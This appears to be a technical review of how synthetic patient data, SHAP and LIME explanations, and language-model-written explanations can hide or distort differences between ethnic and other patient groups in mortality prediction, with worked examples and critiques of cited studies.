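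Tree-based models can find interactions that were not specified in advance. Chang and colleagues tested their subgroup search with a random forest and 4,000 simulated people. When the outcome was unrelated to sex, race or age, the search made no false discoveries. When they changed the outcome pattern for one subgroup, it found the resulting difference in SHAP values. In a mortality model, however, a small ethnic group may have too few deaths for the trees to learn a separate pattern.

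Data can also be skewed in which features they contain. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* examined models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, partly from genetic variants. A variant of the gene VKORC1 had the highest mean absolute SHAP value over all patients, 8.11, but its value was only 0.45 for the 74 Black patients, for whom age (3.84) and weight (2.41) mattered most. The data lacked variants of another gene that are relevant to Black patients, so SHAP couldn't assign any importance to them. A reader who saw only the SHAP values might conclude that genes hardly matter to the dose a Black patient needs.

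### What a generator can do to the slope

A generator learns from real patient records and produces artificial ones with similar statistics. Many generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network makes records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Researchers train the prediction model on the artificial records or on a mixture of real and artificial ones.

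The table shows what happens to the one-slope lactate model under different kinds of skew. The calibration slopes come from real test patients.

| Training records | Learned slope | Calibration slope, group A | Calibration slope, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 10% from group B | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| Synthetic, group B cut to 2% | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| Balanced, each group with its own pattern | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
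| Balanced, group B's records follow group A's pattern | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

In every row, group importance equals the learned slope in both groups, so the attribution gap is always zero.

When a generator cuts group B to 2% of the data, counting the patients in each group reveals the change immediately. An auditor would probably attribute the other changes to noise, because they are small. The importance of lactate rises from 0.75 to 0.79, and the calibration slope in group B falls from 0.40 to 0.38.

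If the model has a single slope, balancing the groups makes it wrong for both. Its predictions become too cautious for group A and remain too extreme for group B. With an interaction, the model learns a slope of 0.8 for group A and 0.3 for group B whatever the groups' proportions, as long as group B has enough patients. Extra real patients from group B would still make the estimate of 0.3 more precise.

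The problem in the last row is the hardest to detect. The generator produced equal numbers of patients from both groups, so counting them reveals nothing wrong, but it gave group B's patients group A's relationship between lactate and risk. Even a model with an interaction learns 0.8 for everyone, because the records no longer contain group B's true relationship.

*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) divides the causes of this kind of mistake into approximation errors and estimation errors. An approximation error occurs when the generator can't represent a group's pattern. MST, one of the generators the paper studies, links the attributes in a tree, without loops, so it can't represent a link between lactate and risk that depends on ethnicity, however many records it learns from. An estimation error occurs when a group has few patients, or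 patients who vary a lot. Privacy protection increases this error because many generators add random noise to the statistics they learn, and the same noise distorts a small group's statistics more than a large group's.

Andrey and colleagues also propose a test in which one model is trained on real records and another on synthetic records, and the resulting drop in performance is compared across groups. In the lactate example, cutting group B to 2% of the records raises the squared error caused by the wrong slope from 0.203 to 0.240 in group B and lowers it from 0.0025 to 0.0001 in group A. Because the real data are the standard, a generator that reproduces them perfectly passes the test, even though the resulting model still uses a slope of 0.75 for everyone.

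One remedy is to train a separate generator for each group, as *Subpopulation-Specific Synthetic EHR for Better Mortality Prediction* (2023) did for under-represented ethnic groups. This prevents the generator from applying the majority's pattern to a smaller group. But Andrey and colleagues point out that it also prevents the generator from using the larger group's data to estimate what the groups have in common. Separate generators for small groups therefore have the same problem as Liu and Luo's separate prediction models, which partly memorised their training patients.

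### Checks that expose a copied pattern

Comparing SHAP values between a model trained on real records and one trained on synthetic records can reveal that the generator copied one group's pattern to another, but only if both models allow interactions with group. If each model has a single lactate slope for both groups, the importance of lactate is 0.75 after training on real records and 0.80 after training on synthetic ones, a difference small enough to seem harmless. If the models include an interaction between lactate and group, the importance in group B is 0.525 after training on real records and 0.80 after training on synthetic ones, while in group A it hardly changes (0.775 and 0.80). Both models need the same real test patients and the same background data, or the comparison will also pick up differences between those.

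Agreement between the two sets of SHAP values shows that the generator preserved what a model learns from the real data, including any errors. Each group's calibration slope still has to be measured on real patients. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) proposes large synthetic cohorts, by age, sex and ethnicity, for testing models on groups with few real patients. That would work if the generator had learned each group's pattern correctly. If it had given group B the pattern of group A, the one-slope model would have a calibration slope of 0.8/0.75 = 1.07 on the synthetic members of group B and would seem well calibrated.

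Another check is to train a classifier to tell real from synthetic records and then explain its predictions. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) did this with census data. One synthetic record described a 17-year-old with an education level of 4, which only 0.7% of real 17-year-olds have. The education level alone made the record look more real, but its combination with age made it look synthetic. Within group B, the same method could detect an implausible combination of lactate and outcome, provided that the classifier can learn combinations and the group has enough real patients for comparison.

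A synthetic data generator's overall quality is weak evidence of its quality for any one group. *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data* (2024) ranked several generators on MIMIC-III, for all patients and within subgroups. On one measure of similarity to the real data, the rankings for older patients and for all patients had a correlation of only 0.27. Some diagnosis codes that were common overall hardly occurred in older patients, which made the measure unreliable for them. The generator that did best overall was less accurate in most subgroups than in the whole population.

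### Four experiments with rebalanced or simulated data

Researchers have tried several ways to repair skewed clinical data. The four experiments below measured representation, accuracy or fairness, and none reported model explanations.

Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, trained three GANs on MIMIC-III and compared each subgroup's share of the synthetic data with its share of the real data. Each subgroup was a combination of survival, ethnicity, age and sex. The researchers counted a subgroup as adequately represented if its synthetic share was between 90% and 111% of its real share, and as highly under-represented if it was below 80%.

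HealthGAN produced far too few Black patients who had died, in every age and sex category. CTGAN produced far too many Black men who had died. Either error changes the death rate in a prediction model's training data. If 10% of Black patients die and a generator keeps all the survivors but only three quarters of the deaths, the synthetic death rate is 7.7%. A model trained on this data would learn too low a risk for Black patients, and SHAP would correctly show that recorded ethnicity, or features correlated with it, lowered their predictions.

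To correct this, Salarian and colleagues generated extra records for combinations of sex, ethnicity and age with fewer than 150 real patients. They kept only those that resembled the real data and that a classifier had trouble telling from real records. They then retrained each generator on the enlarged dataset.

| Generator | Highly under-represented subgroups, before → after | Adequately represented subgroups, before → after |
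|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 25 → 12 | 31 → 44 |
| HealthGAN | 24 → 13 | 25 → 47 |
| CTGAN | 21 → 16 | 22 → 31 |

The paper gives the last HealthGAN figure as 38 in another passage. These figures are counts of records, so a generator that copied the majority's pattern into every group would get a perfect score if the group sizes were balanced. HealthGAN and MedGAN also needed a separate model for each small subgroup, trained on fewer than 150 patients. Salarian and colleagues did not train a prediction model on the generated data and leave that to future work.

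**FairPlay.** Theodorou, Danek and colleagues (2025) studied mortality prediction in *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence*. Their generator uses a language model architecture to learn sequences of diagnoses and laboratory results, given the patient's group and outcome. It then adds synthetic patients until every combination of group and outcome is as common as the most common one. They trained five kinds of prediction model on the enlarged data and tested them on real patients.

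The average F1 score, which combines the share of deaths identified with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.376 to 0.457 on eICU and from 0.296 to 0.329 on MIMIC-IV. AUROC, which depends only on how patients are ranked, stayed about the same. Balancing deaths and survivors mostly shifts the predictions upwards, which can raise F1 without necessarily changing the ranking. In eICU, 8.78% of records ended in death, and raising that share to 50% multiplies the odds of death by 10.4. A patient with a 10% risk then gets a prediction of about 54%, which is above the usual 50% threshold.

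Discarding survivors until the classes were balanced raised the average F1 score on eICU to 0.442, most of the way to FairPlay's result. On MIMIC-IV, the same method cut the score to 0.109, so the synthetic records were a much better way to balance that dataset.

FairPlay hardly changed the differences between racial groups on MIMIC-IV. The ratio of F1 scores between minority groups and White patients fell from 1.217 to 1.197, where 1 is equality, and an index of inequality across groups fell from 0.0106 to 0.0105. FairPlay helped more with differences by age and sex on eICU.

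Balancing each group's outcomes would also change SHAP values. In the data of Meng and colleagues, 15.1% of patients with unknown ethnicity died, compared with 6.6% of White patients. If a generator raised both death rates to 50%, a logistic regression that used ethnicity would add 1.73 to the predicted log-odds of death for patients with unknown ethnicity and 2.65 for White patients. The signed attribution gap for ethnicity would shift by 0.92, even though the patients themselves had not changed. FairPlay's own prediction models used only diagnoses and laboratory values, so any such shift would have to spread across features correlated with race. An auditor comparing explanations before and after balancing should expect these shifts, which are not evidence that the model has become fairer.

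In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, 200 records from MIMIC-IV and asked it for realistic new ones that would be fair by race. The predicted outcome was a hospital stay of more than four days, not death. Black patients made up 18% of the real records and 49% of the synthetic ones. A model trained on the synthetic records had an AUROC of 0.644 on real patients, compared with 0.851 for a model trained on real records.

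The difference between Black and White patients in the share flagged fell from 0.065 to 0.001, but this is poor evidence of fairness because the model had also lost most of its ability to distinguish long stays from short ones. The paper emphasises a precision of 0.905 and a recall of 0.969, but these don't fit the AUROC. All three could be true of one test set only if at least 77% of the patients had the outcome, and then the precision of 0.701 after training on real records would be worse than flagging patients at random. The paper defines precision and recall elsewhere as measures of how realistic and varied the synthetic records are, which may have caused the confusion.

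If the 200 examples had the usual racial mix, about 36 were Black patients. In the lactate example, with the same scatter as before, a slope of 0.3 estimated from 36 patients has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.63. A generator that must produce half of a dataset from 36 patients has to take much of the pattern from the White patients or from its general knowledge, so copying is likely.

*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) simulated clinical datasets, each with one known kind of bias, and tested whether the remedy matched to that bias worked. In one, features relate to the outcome differently in each group, but a single model has to serve all groups. This is the general form of the lactate problem, and the matching remedy was a separate classifier for each group. Other datasets had too few members of a group, wrong outcome labels near the decision boundary, or measurements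 shifted in one group.

On the simulated data, single remedies reduced the gap in equalized odds by 0.0175 on average and combinations reduced it by 0.0331, while AUROC fell slightly. Souligne and colleagues then applied the same remedies to models that predicted strokes within two years from real records of 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single remedy narrowed the gap, and on average it widened by 0.072. With combinations, 26.2% of the runs narrowed the gap, and on average it widened by 0.163. In one of the best results, reweighting the patients and training a random forest on balanced samples cut the gap from 0.063 to 0.014.

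A remedy may fail on real data because the data have a different bias from the one it was designed for, or several biases at once. SHAP comparisons might help identify the bias, but FairSelect doesn't include them. The researchers know the true cause of the bias in the simulated data, so these datasets would be good for testing which biases group-level SHAP can detect.

### SHAP values from real and synthetic records, by group

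Comparing SHAP rankings from models trained on real and synthetic data is an established way to check the synthetic data. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) proposed summarising the agreement between the two rankings in one score. *A Multifaceted Benchmarking of Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Models* (2022) counted how many of the 20 or 25 most important features the two models shared.

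*A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation* (Josling, Diouf and Khanna, 2026) compared feature importance rankings for hospital mortality on MIMIC-III, using only information available at the start of intensive care. The pattern of important features was similar whether the model was trained on real or synthetic records. These comparisons all cover the whole population, so they mostly reflect the largest group. In the lactate example with an interaction, copying group A's pattern into group B would only raise lactate's global importance from 0.75 to 0.80.

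The clearest exception is *Bt-GAN* (2024), in which Ramachandranpillai, Sikder and colleagues trained in-hospital mortality models on real MIMIC-III records and on records from three generators: HealthGAN, FairGAN and their own Bt-GAN. Within each ethnic group, they then ranked ethnicity against the other features by SHAP importance.

| Training records | Gap in AUROC, White and Black | Gap in share predicted to die | Importance of ethnicity |
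|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.043 | 4.6 points | High for White patients |
| HealthGAN | 0.082 | 15.4 points | High for White patients |
| FairGAN | 0.021 | 0.4 points | High for White patients |
| Bt-GAN | 0.001 | 0.0 points | Lower and more even |

HealthGAN roughly doubled the gap in AUROC and tripled the gap in predicted deaths, but the explanations followed much the same pattern as for the real data. FairGAN nearly removed the gap in predicted deaths, and the pattern was again the same. Rankings of ethnicity were therefore a poor way to detect how these generators had changed the gaps.

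The high rank for White patients matches what Meng and colleagues found on MIMIC-IV, and it may likewise come from the baseline or from how ethnicity was coded. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues specify neither in their description of the SHAP analysis.

The even pattern under Bt-GAN follows from its design. During training, a penalty pushes the generator towards records in which features and outcomes together carry no information about ethnicity. If the penalty succeeded completely, the link between lactate and death would be the same in every group, and a model trained on these records could not learn that the link differs. SHAP values for ethnicity would then have to be low and equal, even if the true slopes were 0.8 and 0.3. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues set the penalty to a middle value because a stronger one reduced accuracy sharply. They measured AUROC and the share of patients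 predicted to die, but not calibration within groups, which would reveal a copied pattern.

Comparisons by group are also lacking outside synthetic data research. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence For The Detection and Characterisation of Stage B Heart Failure* (2026) reviewed twenty studies that used explanation methods to detect early heart failure. A few built separate models by sex or ethnicity, but none of these compared explanations between groups.

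### Explanations written by language models

Some hospitals may prefer a plain-language paragraph to a chart of SHAP values, and a language model can write one. The language model is then a second generator between the patient and the reader, and it may add its own skew. This raises the question of how well a language model explains another model's prediction. That task differs from the one in the earlier audit, where Qwen3-32B made the prediction itself.

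Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost on 2,353 stays from a demonstration version of eICU (AUROC 0.855) for *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*. They gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, each patient's first-day data and XGBoost's predicted risk, and asked it for an explanation. They also tried a four-step version that interpreted the data, applied clinical guidelines, weighed possible causes and then wrote the explanation.

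Each text's score measures the overlap between the factors it names and the three features with the largest absolute SHAP values. The score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number of different features in the two lists together. Two lists of three with one feature in common score 1/5 = 0.2.

| | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with top SHAP features | 0.171 | 0.077 |
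| Direction agrees with the predicted risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Use of clinical guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |

In half of the cases, the single-prompt explanation shared no feature with SHAP's top three. If both lists had three entries, choosing at random from the 17 clinical variables would score about 0.11. The single prompt's 95% interval, 0.075 to 0.279, includes that value, so the prompt isn't clearly better than chance. The four-step version scored lower than the single prompt. The explanations became more medically grounded as they moved further from what XGBoost had used.

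The language model received the patient's data and the predicted risk but not the SHAP values, so it could only write a medically plausible explanation that fit both. For a group B patient with high lactate, that explanation would describe high lactate as dangerous, which is consistent with the inflated SHAP value. Neither would show the reader that the prediction model exaggerates the effect for this patient. Giving the language model the SHAP values would make its text match the prediction model more closely, but would not correct that error.

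The overlap figures come from 14 patients and one small model, which is far from the strongest available in 2026. Zhu and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups. If the 14 patients had the same ethnic mix as the full eICU database, one or two would be African American.

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared explanations across demographic groups, but without a prediction model. Each prompt described a person, stated a decision about hiring, medical triage, credit or a legal risk, and asked a language model to justify it. The prompts in each pair were identical except for the person's demographic details, mainly signalled by names. Five models answered 80 pairs each, and Veldanda measured how the two answers in each pair differed in length, number of reasons, sentiment, hedging, reading level and other features.

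All eight measures showed differences at p-values below 10⁻⁶², but the tests used absolute differences, which are above zero whenever two texts are not identical. If trivial changes in wording made the length of an explanation vary with a standard deviation of 26 words, two explanations would differ by about 29 words on average even if the group had no effect. The observed average was 29.9. The study has no control that compares two names from the same group, which would measure this background variation.

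Signed differences are the better test, for the same reason that an audit needs signed group means alongside group importance. The signed differences by race were small and not significant. Over 145 pairs, explanations for minority applicants averaged 2.2 words shorter than those for White applicants. Women's explanations were 17.3 words longer than men's, and Muslims received 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than Christians. Both of these differences were significant before any correction for the number of tests.

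The choice of language model mattered more. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 words for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well for everyone, didn't significantly reduce the differences in length or tone. Only 35 of the 145 race pairs concerned medical triage, too few to rule out a racial difference in how these models explain medical decisions.

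## When explanations are less accurate for some groups, and what clinicians do with them

Attributions can differ between groups because the model relies on different features for different patients. They can also differ because the explanations describe the model less accurately for one group than for another. In that case, the model may treat both groups alike, or it may treat them differently in ways the explanations don't show. Comparing attributions can't distinguish these possibilities, so an auditor also has to measure how accurate the explanations are in each group.

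### Fidelity and fidelity gaps

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces what the model does. Measuring it requires an explanation that makes its own predictions. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a common alternative to SHAP, produces such explanations. For one patient, it creates thousands of slightly altered copies of the patient's record, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear formula to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and its prediction for the patient can differ from the model's.

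Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define fidelity as the average agreement between the two over *N* patients:

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\bigl(B(x_i),E(x_i)\bigr)$$

$B(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for patient *i*, $E(x_i)$ is the explanation's prediction, and *L* measures how well they agree. When *L* is accuracy, *F* is the share of patients for whom the two yes-or-no predictions match. The paper also uses mean error, and AUROC calculated with the model's yes-or-no predictions in place of real outcomes.

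Two figures summarise the differences between groups. The maximum gap from average is the fidelity over all patients minus the fidelity in the group where it is lowest. The mean gap between groups is the average absolute difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups. Suppose fidelity is 96% in a group with 90% of the patients and 86% in a group with the other 10%. Overall fidelity is 95%, so the maximum gap from average is 9 points and the mean gap between groups is 10. If the two fidelities were swapped, the mean gap between groups would still be 10 points, but the maximum gap from average would be only 1. An audit should therefore report the fidelity of each group as well as the summary figures.

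Balagopalan and colleagues also proved a theorem about when an explanation misrepresents the difference between two groups in the share of patients flagged. Write the explanation's prediction as the model's prediction plus an error, $E(x_i)=B(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$. Averaging within each group and subtracting one group from the other gives

$$\text{gap}_E-\text{gap}_B=\bar\varepsilon_{1}-\bar\varepsilon_{0}$$

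The explanation shows the model's gap correctly only if its mean error is the same in both groups. For example:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the model flags | 18% | 30% | 12 points |
| Share the explanation flags | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| Mean error of the explanation | +2 points | −6 points | −8 points |

An auditor who read only the explanation would see a third of the real gap. This calculation has to count wrong flags and wrong clearances with opposite signs, because accuracy alone can miss the problem. Suppose the explanation disagrees with the model on 8% of patients in each group, so its fidelity measured by accuracy is 92% in both. If it wrongly flags 5% and wrongly clears 3% in group A, and wrongly flags 1% and wrongly clears 7% in group B, these errors produce the table above.

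The theorem covers the share of patients flagged. For missed deaths, an auditor can make the same comparison using only the patients who died.

### The first measurements

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets and left sex or race out of the inputs. The table gives their results for LIME explanations of the neural networks, in percentage points.

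| Dataset | Groups | Maximum gap from average (accuracy) | Mean gap between groups (accuracy) | Mean gap between groups (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, 48,842 people | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Passing the bar exam, 20,427 law students | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Death in intensive care, 21,139 stays in MIMIC-III | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Reoffending, 6,150 defendants | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

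The paper's headline figures are gaps of up to 7% between groups and fidelity up to 21% below average for a disadvantaged group. The 7% fits the AUROC column, but the accuracy gap between men and women in the income data was almost three times as large. The smallest group did not always have the least accurate explanations. In the income data, the maximum gap from average is a third of the gap between groups, so the group with less accurate explanations made up about two-thirds of the people. That fits men, who are the majority in this dataset.

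In the intensive care data, the researchers compared men with women, not ethnic groups. They tested LIME and two global explanations, which imitate the model for all patients at once. One was a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, and the other was a small decision tree. The table gives the gap in AUROC between men and women.

| Explanation | Logistic regression | Neural network |
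|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Decision tree | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| SHAP, all features | 0 | 0 |

The 8.1-point gap is larger than the difference in the logistic regression's own performance for men and women, which was 3.6 points of AUROC. The model flagged nearly the same share of each sex, so a model can look fair by that criterion and still have an explanation that is much better for one group. The same tree had a gap of only 1.2 points when measured by accuracy. Few patients die in intensive care, so a tree that predicts survival for almost everyone agrees with the model on most patients, even if it ranks them badly.

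Attempts to close the gaps had mixed results. Retraining LIME's formulas with more weight on the cases they had got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three datasets, but not on the reoffending data. Training the decision tree on equal numbers from each group did not consistently narrow the gaps, and it widened the gap for the logistic regression on the intensive care data. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained a fairer neural network on the intensive care data, the tree's accuracy gap fell slightly, from 2.0 to 1.6 points, but its AUROC gap rose from 3.0 to 4.1 points.

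### Why SHAP's gap of zero proves little

SHAP's gaps were zero because the baseline plus a patient's SHAP values always equals the model's prediction. The error in the theorem is then zero for every patient, so SHAP exactly reproduces the gap in average predicted risk between two groups.

But any division of the prediction that adds up would pass this test. In the two-feature model from the first section, a patient over 75 with high lactate has SHAP values of +14 for age and +16 for lactate. Crediting all 30 points to age would give the same total and perfect fidelity. KernelSHAP forces its estimates to add up, so even very rough estimates have no fidelity gap. The individual SHAP values can still be less accurate in one group, for two reasons.

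**Sampling error.** With dozens of features, the software often estimates SHAP values from a sample of feature orders or feature sets. The resulting error depends on how much a feature's contribution changes with the order, which differs between patients. Suppose an auditor explains the same two-feature model with different background data, in which only 20% of patients are over 75 and, independently, only 20% have high lactate. For the patient with both features, age then adds 8 points if it becomes known first and 29 if lactate does, so its SHAP value is about +19 instead of +14. Lactate's SHAP value rises from +16 to about +22. For a younger patient with normal lactate, age subtracts 2 points if it becomes known first and 1 if lactate does. The true SHAP values put lactate ahead of age for both patients. If the software samples 100 random orders, it will wrongly put age first in about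 7% of the explanations for the older, sicker patient and almost never for the other one.

A group with more patients of the first kind therefore gets more wrong rankings from the same software settings. Sampling more feature orders would make each patient's explanation more accurate, but collecting more patients would not, because the error doesn't come from the group being small.

Marginal SHAP creates more implausible combinations of values for patients who are unlike most of the background data. Suppose 5% of the background patients have kidney failure, with high creatinine and high blood urea nitrogen, while both are normal in everyone else. When SHAP keeps only a patient's creatinine, it fills in urea nitrogen from the background patients. For a patient with kidney failure, 95% of the artificial patients this creates are mismatched, with high creatinine and normal urea nitrogen. For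 a patient without it, 5% are mismatched, with normal creatinine and high urea nitrogen. If 12% of group B and 4% of group A have kidney failure, about 16% of the artificial patients are mismatched in group B and 9% in group A. Group B's explanations then depend more on how the model behaves for combinations of values that real patients rarely have.

The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes another measure of explanation quality that can be applied to SHAP. The measure hides the features that the explanation ranks as most important for each person and records how much the model's predictions deteriorate. An auditor can compare groups by the average deterioration or by the share of people for whom it passes a threshold. A small deterioration may mean that the explanation picked the wrong features, but it also occurs when the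 explanation is right and the model relies a little on each of many features.

### Charts that show only the top features

Most SHAP charts show only a handful of features, which can create a fidelity gap between groups even when every SHAP value is exact. Balagopalan and colleagues found that SHAP's gaps were no longer zero once they limited explanations to a subset of the features. On the intensive care data, the gaps grew as they included fewer features.

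Suppose a mortality model has 20 features, and each patient's absolute SHAP values add up to 2.5 on the log-odds scale. The five largest values make up 80% of that total in group A and 55% in group B. The table shows one patient from each group, both with a predicted risk of 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Total of absolute SHAP values | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Top five features | 2.0 | 1.375 |
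| The other 15 features | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Risk implied by the top five if the others all raise the risk | 13% | 8% |
| Risk implied by the top five if the others all lower the risk | 29% | 44% |

The two charts would look equally complete, but the one for the patient in group B leaves out more than twice as much. The last two rows show the extremes. Hidden features usually cancel each other out in part, so the typical error is smaller in both groups, though it would still tend to be larger in group B.

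The auditor can calculate a chart's coverage from the table of SHAP values. For each patient, coverage is the sum of the absolute values on the chart divided by the sum of all the absolute values, and the auditor averages this within each group. If the chart shows the same five features for everyone, chosen by global importance, coverage will often be lowest in the smallest groups, because the chart leaves out features that matter mainly for them. A bar for the net effect of all other features makes the chart add up to the prediction again, but doesn't show what those features are.

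Another option is to show as many features as it takes to reach 80% coverage for each patient. If the other 15 features share the remainder equally, patients in group B need 14 features and patients in group A need five. This evens out the coverage but gives clinicians a much longer chart to read for patients in group B. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) treats complexity as a part of explanation quality that can differ between groups, along with fidelity and stability under small changes in the input. The paper covers several explanation methods, including SHAP, but like most of the evidence on this question, it doesn't use patient data. Its data are on credit, students' grades, income and reoffending.

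### Where the gaps come from

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for causes in the data and the model instead of the explanation method. They simulated an advantaged and a disadvantaged group and changed one property of the data at a time:

- the disadvantaged group's share of the training data, from 5% to 50%
- how much of the disadvantaged group's normal range of values the training data covered, from 100% down to 20%
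- how strongly the relationship between a feature and the outcome differed between the groups
- how much an influential feature that the model never received affected the outcome

The tests mainly used LIME. Gaps in explanation quality widened when coverage was poorer, when relationships differed more between groups, and when the missing feature was more influential. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models. Real income data gave consistent results for differing relationships and missing features.

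In the lactate example from the previous section, if the true slope is 0.8 in group A and 0.3 in group B, a linear model learns 0.75 for everybody. LIME, which is also linear, can reproduce that model almost perfectly in both groups, so there is no fidelity gap, even though the model is badly wrong for group B. A neural network could learn both slopes and predict better for group B, but its more complicated behaviour would be harder for a linear formula to copy, so improving the model can create a fidelity gap.

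Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, argue that the explanation methods themselves contribute to differences in explanation quality between groups. They tested six methods, including SHAP, on five language models. Two datasets paired sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". A third was the COMPAS data on reoffending, rewritten as text. They scored every explanation on seven measures and compared the scores for male and female inputs.

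Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 3,647 (72.4%) showed a significant difference between the genders, compared with about 250 expected by chance at a 5% threshold. The difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation in 54.8% of all combinations and 59% of those using SHAP. To rule out bias from earlier training data, Dhaini and colleagues trained two of the models from scratch on perfectly balanced sentence pairs. More than 80% of the runs still showed a significant difference.

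Balanced data don't guarantee a model that works the same way for both genders, however. The task in the balanced dataset was to classify sentences as male or female, which a model can do by looking for female words and calling everything else male. Deleting "she" would then change the prediction, but deleting "he" would not. A measure that deletes the most important words and records the drop in the model's confidence would therefore differ between the genders even if the explanations were perfectly accurate. The results partly fit this account. For each model, the different explanation methods often favoured the same gender on the fidelity measures, and Dhaini and colleagues conclude that which gender is favoured depends mostly on the model. The largest of the five models has about 355 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and all the tasks were text classification, so the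 percentages don't carry over to a mortality model built on laboratory values.

### A finding about minority patients that has no source

The most relevant result for hospitals would be a comparison of fidelity between ethnic groups. According to Popoola and Sheppard's survey, a 2020 paper made this comparison for SHAP and LIME in healthcare predictions and found significantly lower fidelity and stability for minority patients. Popoola and Sheppard rely on this finding repeatedly, including as evidence that too little training data for a group distorts its explanations.

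The survey cites *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) for this claim, but the paper doesn't support it. Its experiments use the census income data and COMPAS, not patient data, and it doesn't measure the fidelity of explanations by group.

Begley and colleagues showed a different way that an accurate explanation can mislead. They took a model that predicted income and retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex. The importance of sex fell to zero, correctly, because the new model no longer used it. But the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of people, and the difference between the proportions of men and women predicted to be high earners fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The new model had shifted to relying on marital status and family relationship. SHAP described both models faithfully, so a fidelity test would not have revealed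 a problem.

### What clinicians do with explanations

An inaccurate explanation harms patients only if it changes a decision. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated this effect in law school admissions. In the simulation, an admissions officer sees a prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam and an explanation of that prediction. The officer's chance of deciding correctly depends on whether the prediction is right and whether the explanation is faithful. The gap in correct decisions between men and women widened as the gap in explanation fidelity increased from 0 to 15 points. With more than 60,000 applicants a year, the simulation implied that the fidelity gap alone would cause over 200 wrong decisions, or about one per 300 applicants. The researchers based the officer's behaviour on earlier studies of a different task and describe their assumptions as strong.

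Experiments with real clinicians have tested whether an explanation helps people notice that a model is wrong, but they haven't varied fidelity between patient groups in this way. In a randomised study in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians nine descriptions of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause (Physician's Weekly, 2023). They assessed two of the cases without AI as a baseline.

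In PSL Hub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions. Adding explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased model. The explanations were based on images, so the study did not directly test SHAP charts, but it is still strong evidence against relying on clinicians to detect a biased model from its explanations.

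Suppose a model works normally for 90% of patients and is biased for an ethnic group that makes up the other 10%. If clinicians respond as they did in the experiment, diagnostic accuracy would rise by 4.4 points for the larger group and fall by 11.3 points for the smaller one. Average accuracy would still rise by 0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 11.3 = 2.8 points, so a hospital that measured only the average would count the model as a success.

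*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes a later experiment in *Nature Medicine* with primary care physicians and members of the public. It reports that adding explanations to an AI recommendation did more harm than good in some situations, possibly because explanations are too persuasive.

Studies of SHAP have mainly measured persuasion. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three ways of presenting a decision support system's advice to clinicians: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a written clinical explanation. Acceptance was highest with the written explanation. The average usability score, out of 100, was 60.3 for the result alone, 68.5 with SHAP and 72.7 with the added text. Clinicians also reported more confidence in using the system and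 less inconsistency in it.

One of the study's measures was the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own first answer towards the system's. A clinician who first estimates a risk of 10%, sees a prediction of 30% and settles on 20% has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. If the right answer was 10%, the clinician moved 10 points in the wrong direction, and a more convincing explanation would have moved the estimate further. If a model is less accurate for one ethnic group, better-written explanations could therefore increase the harm to that group.

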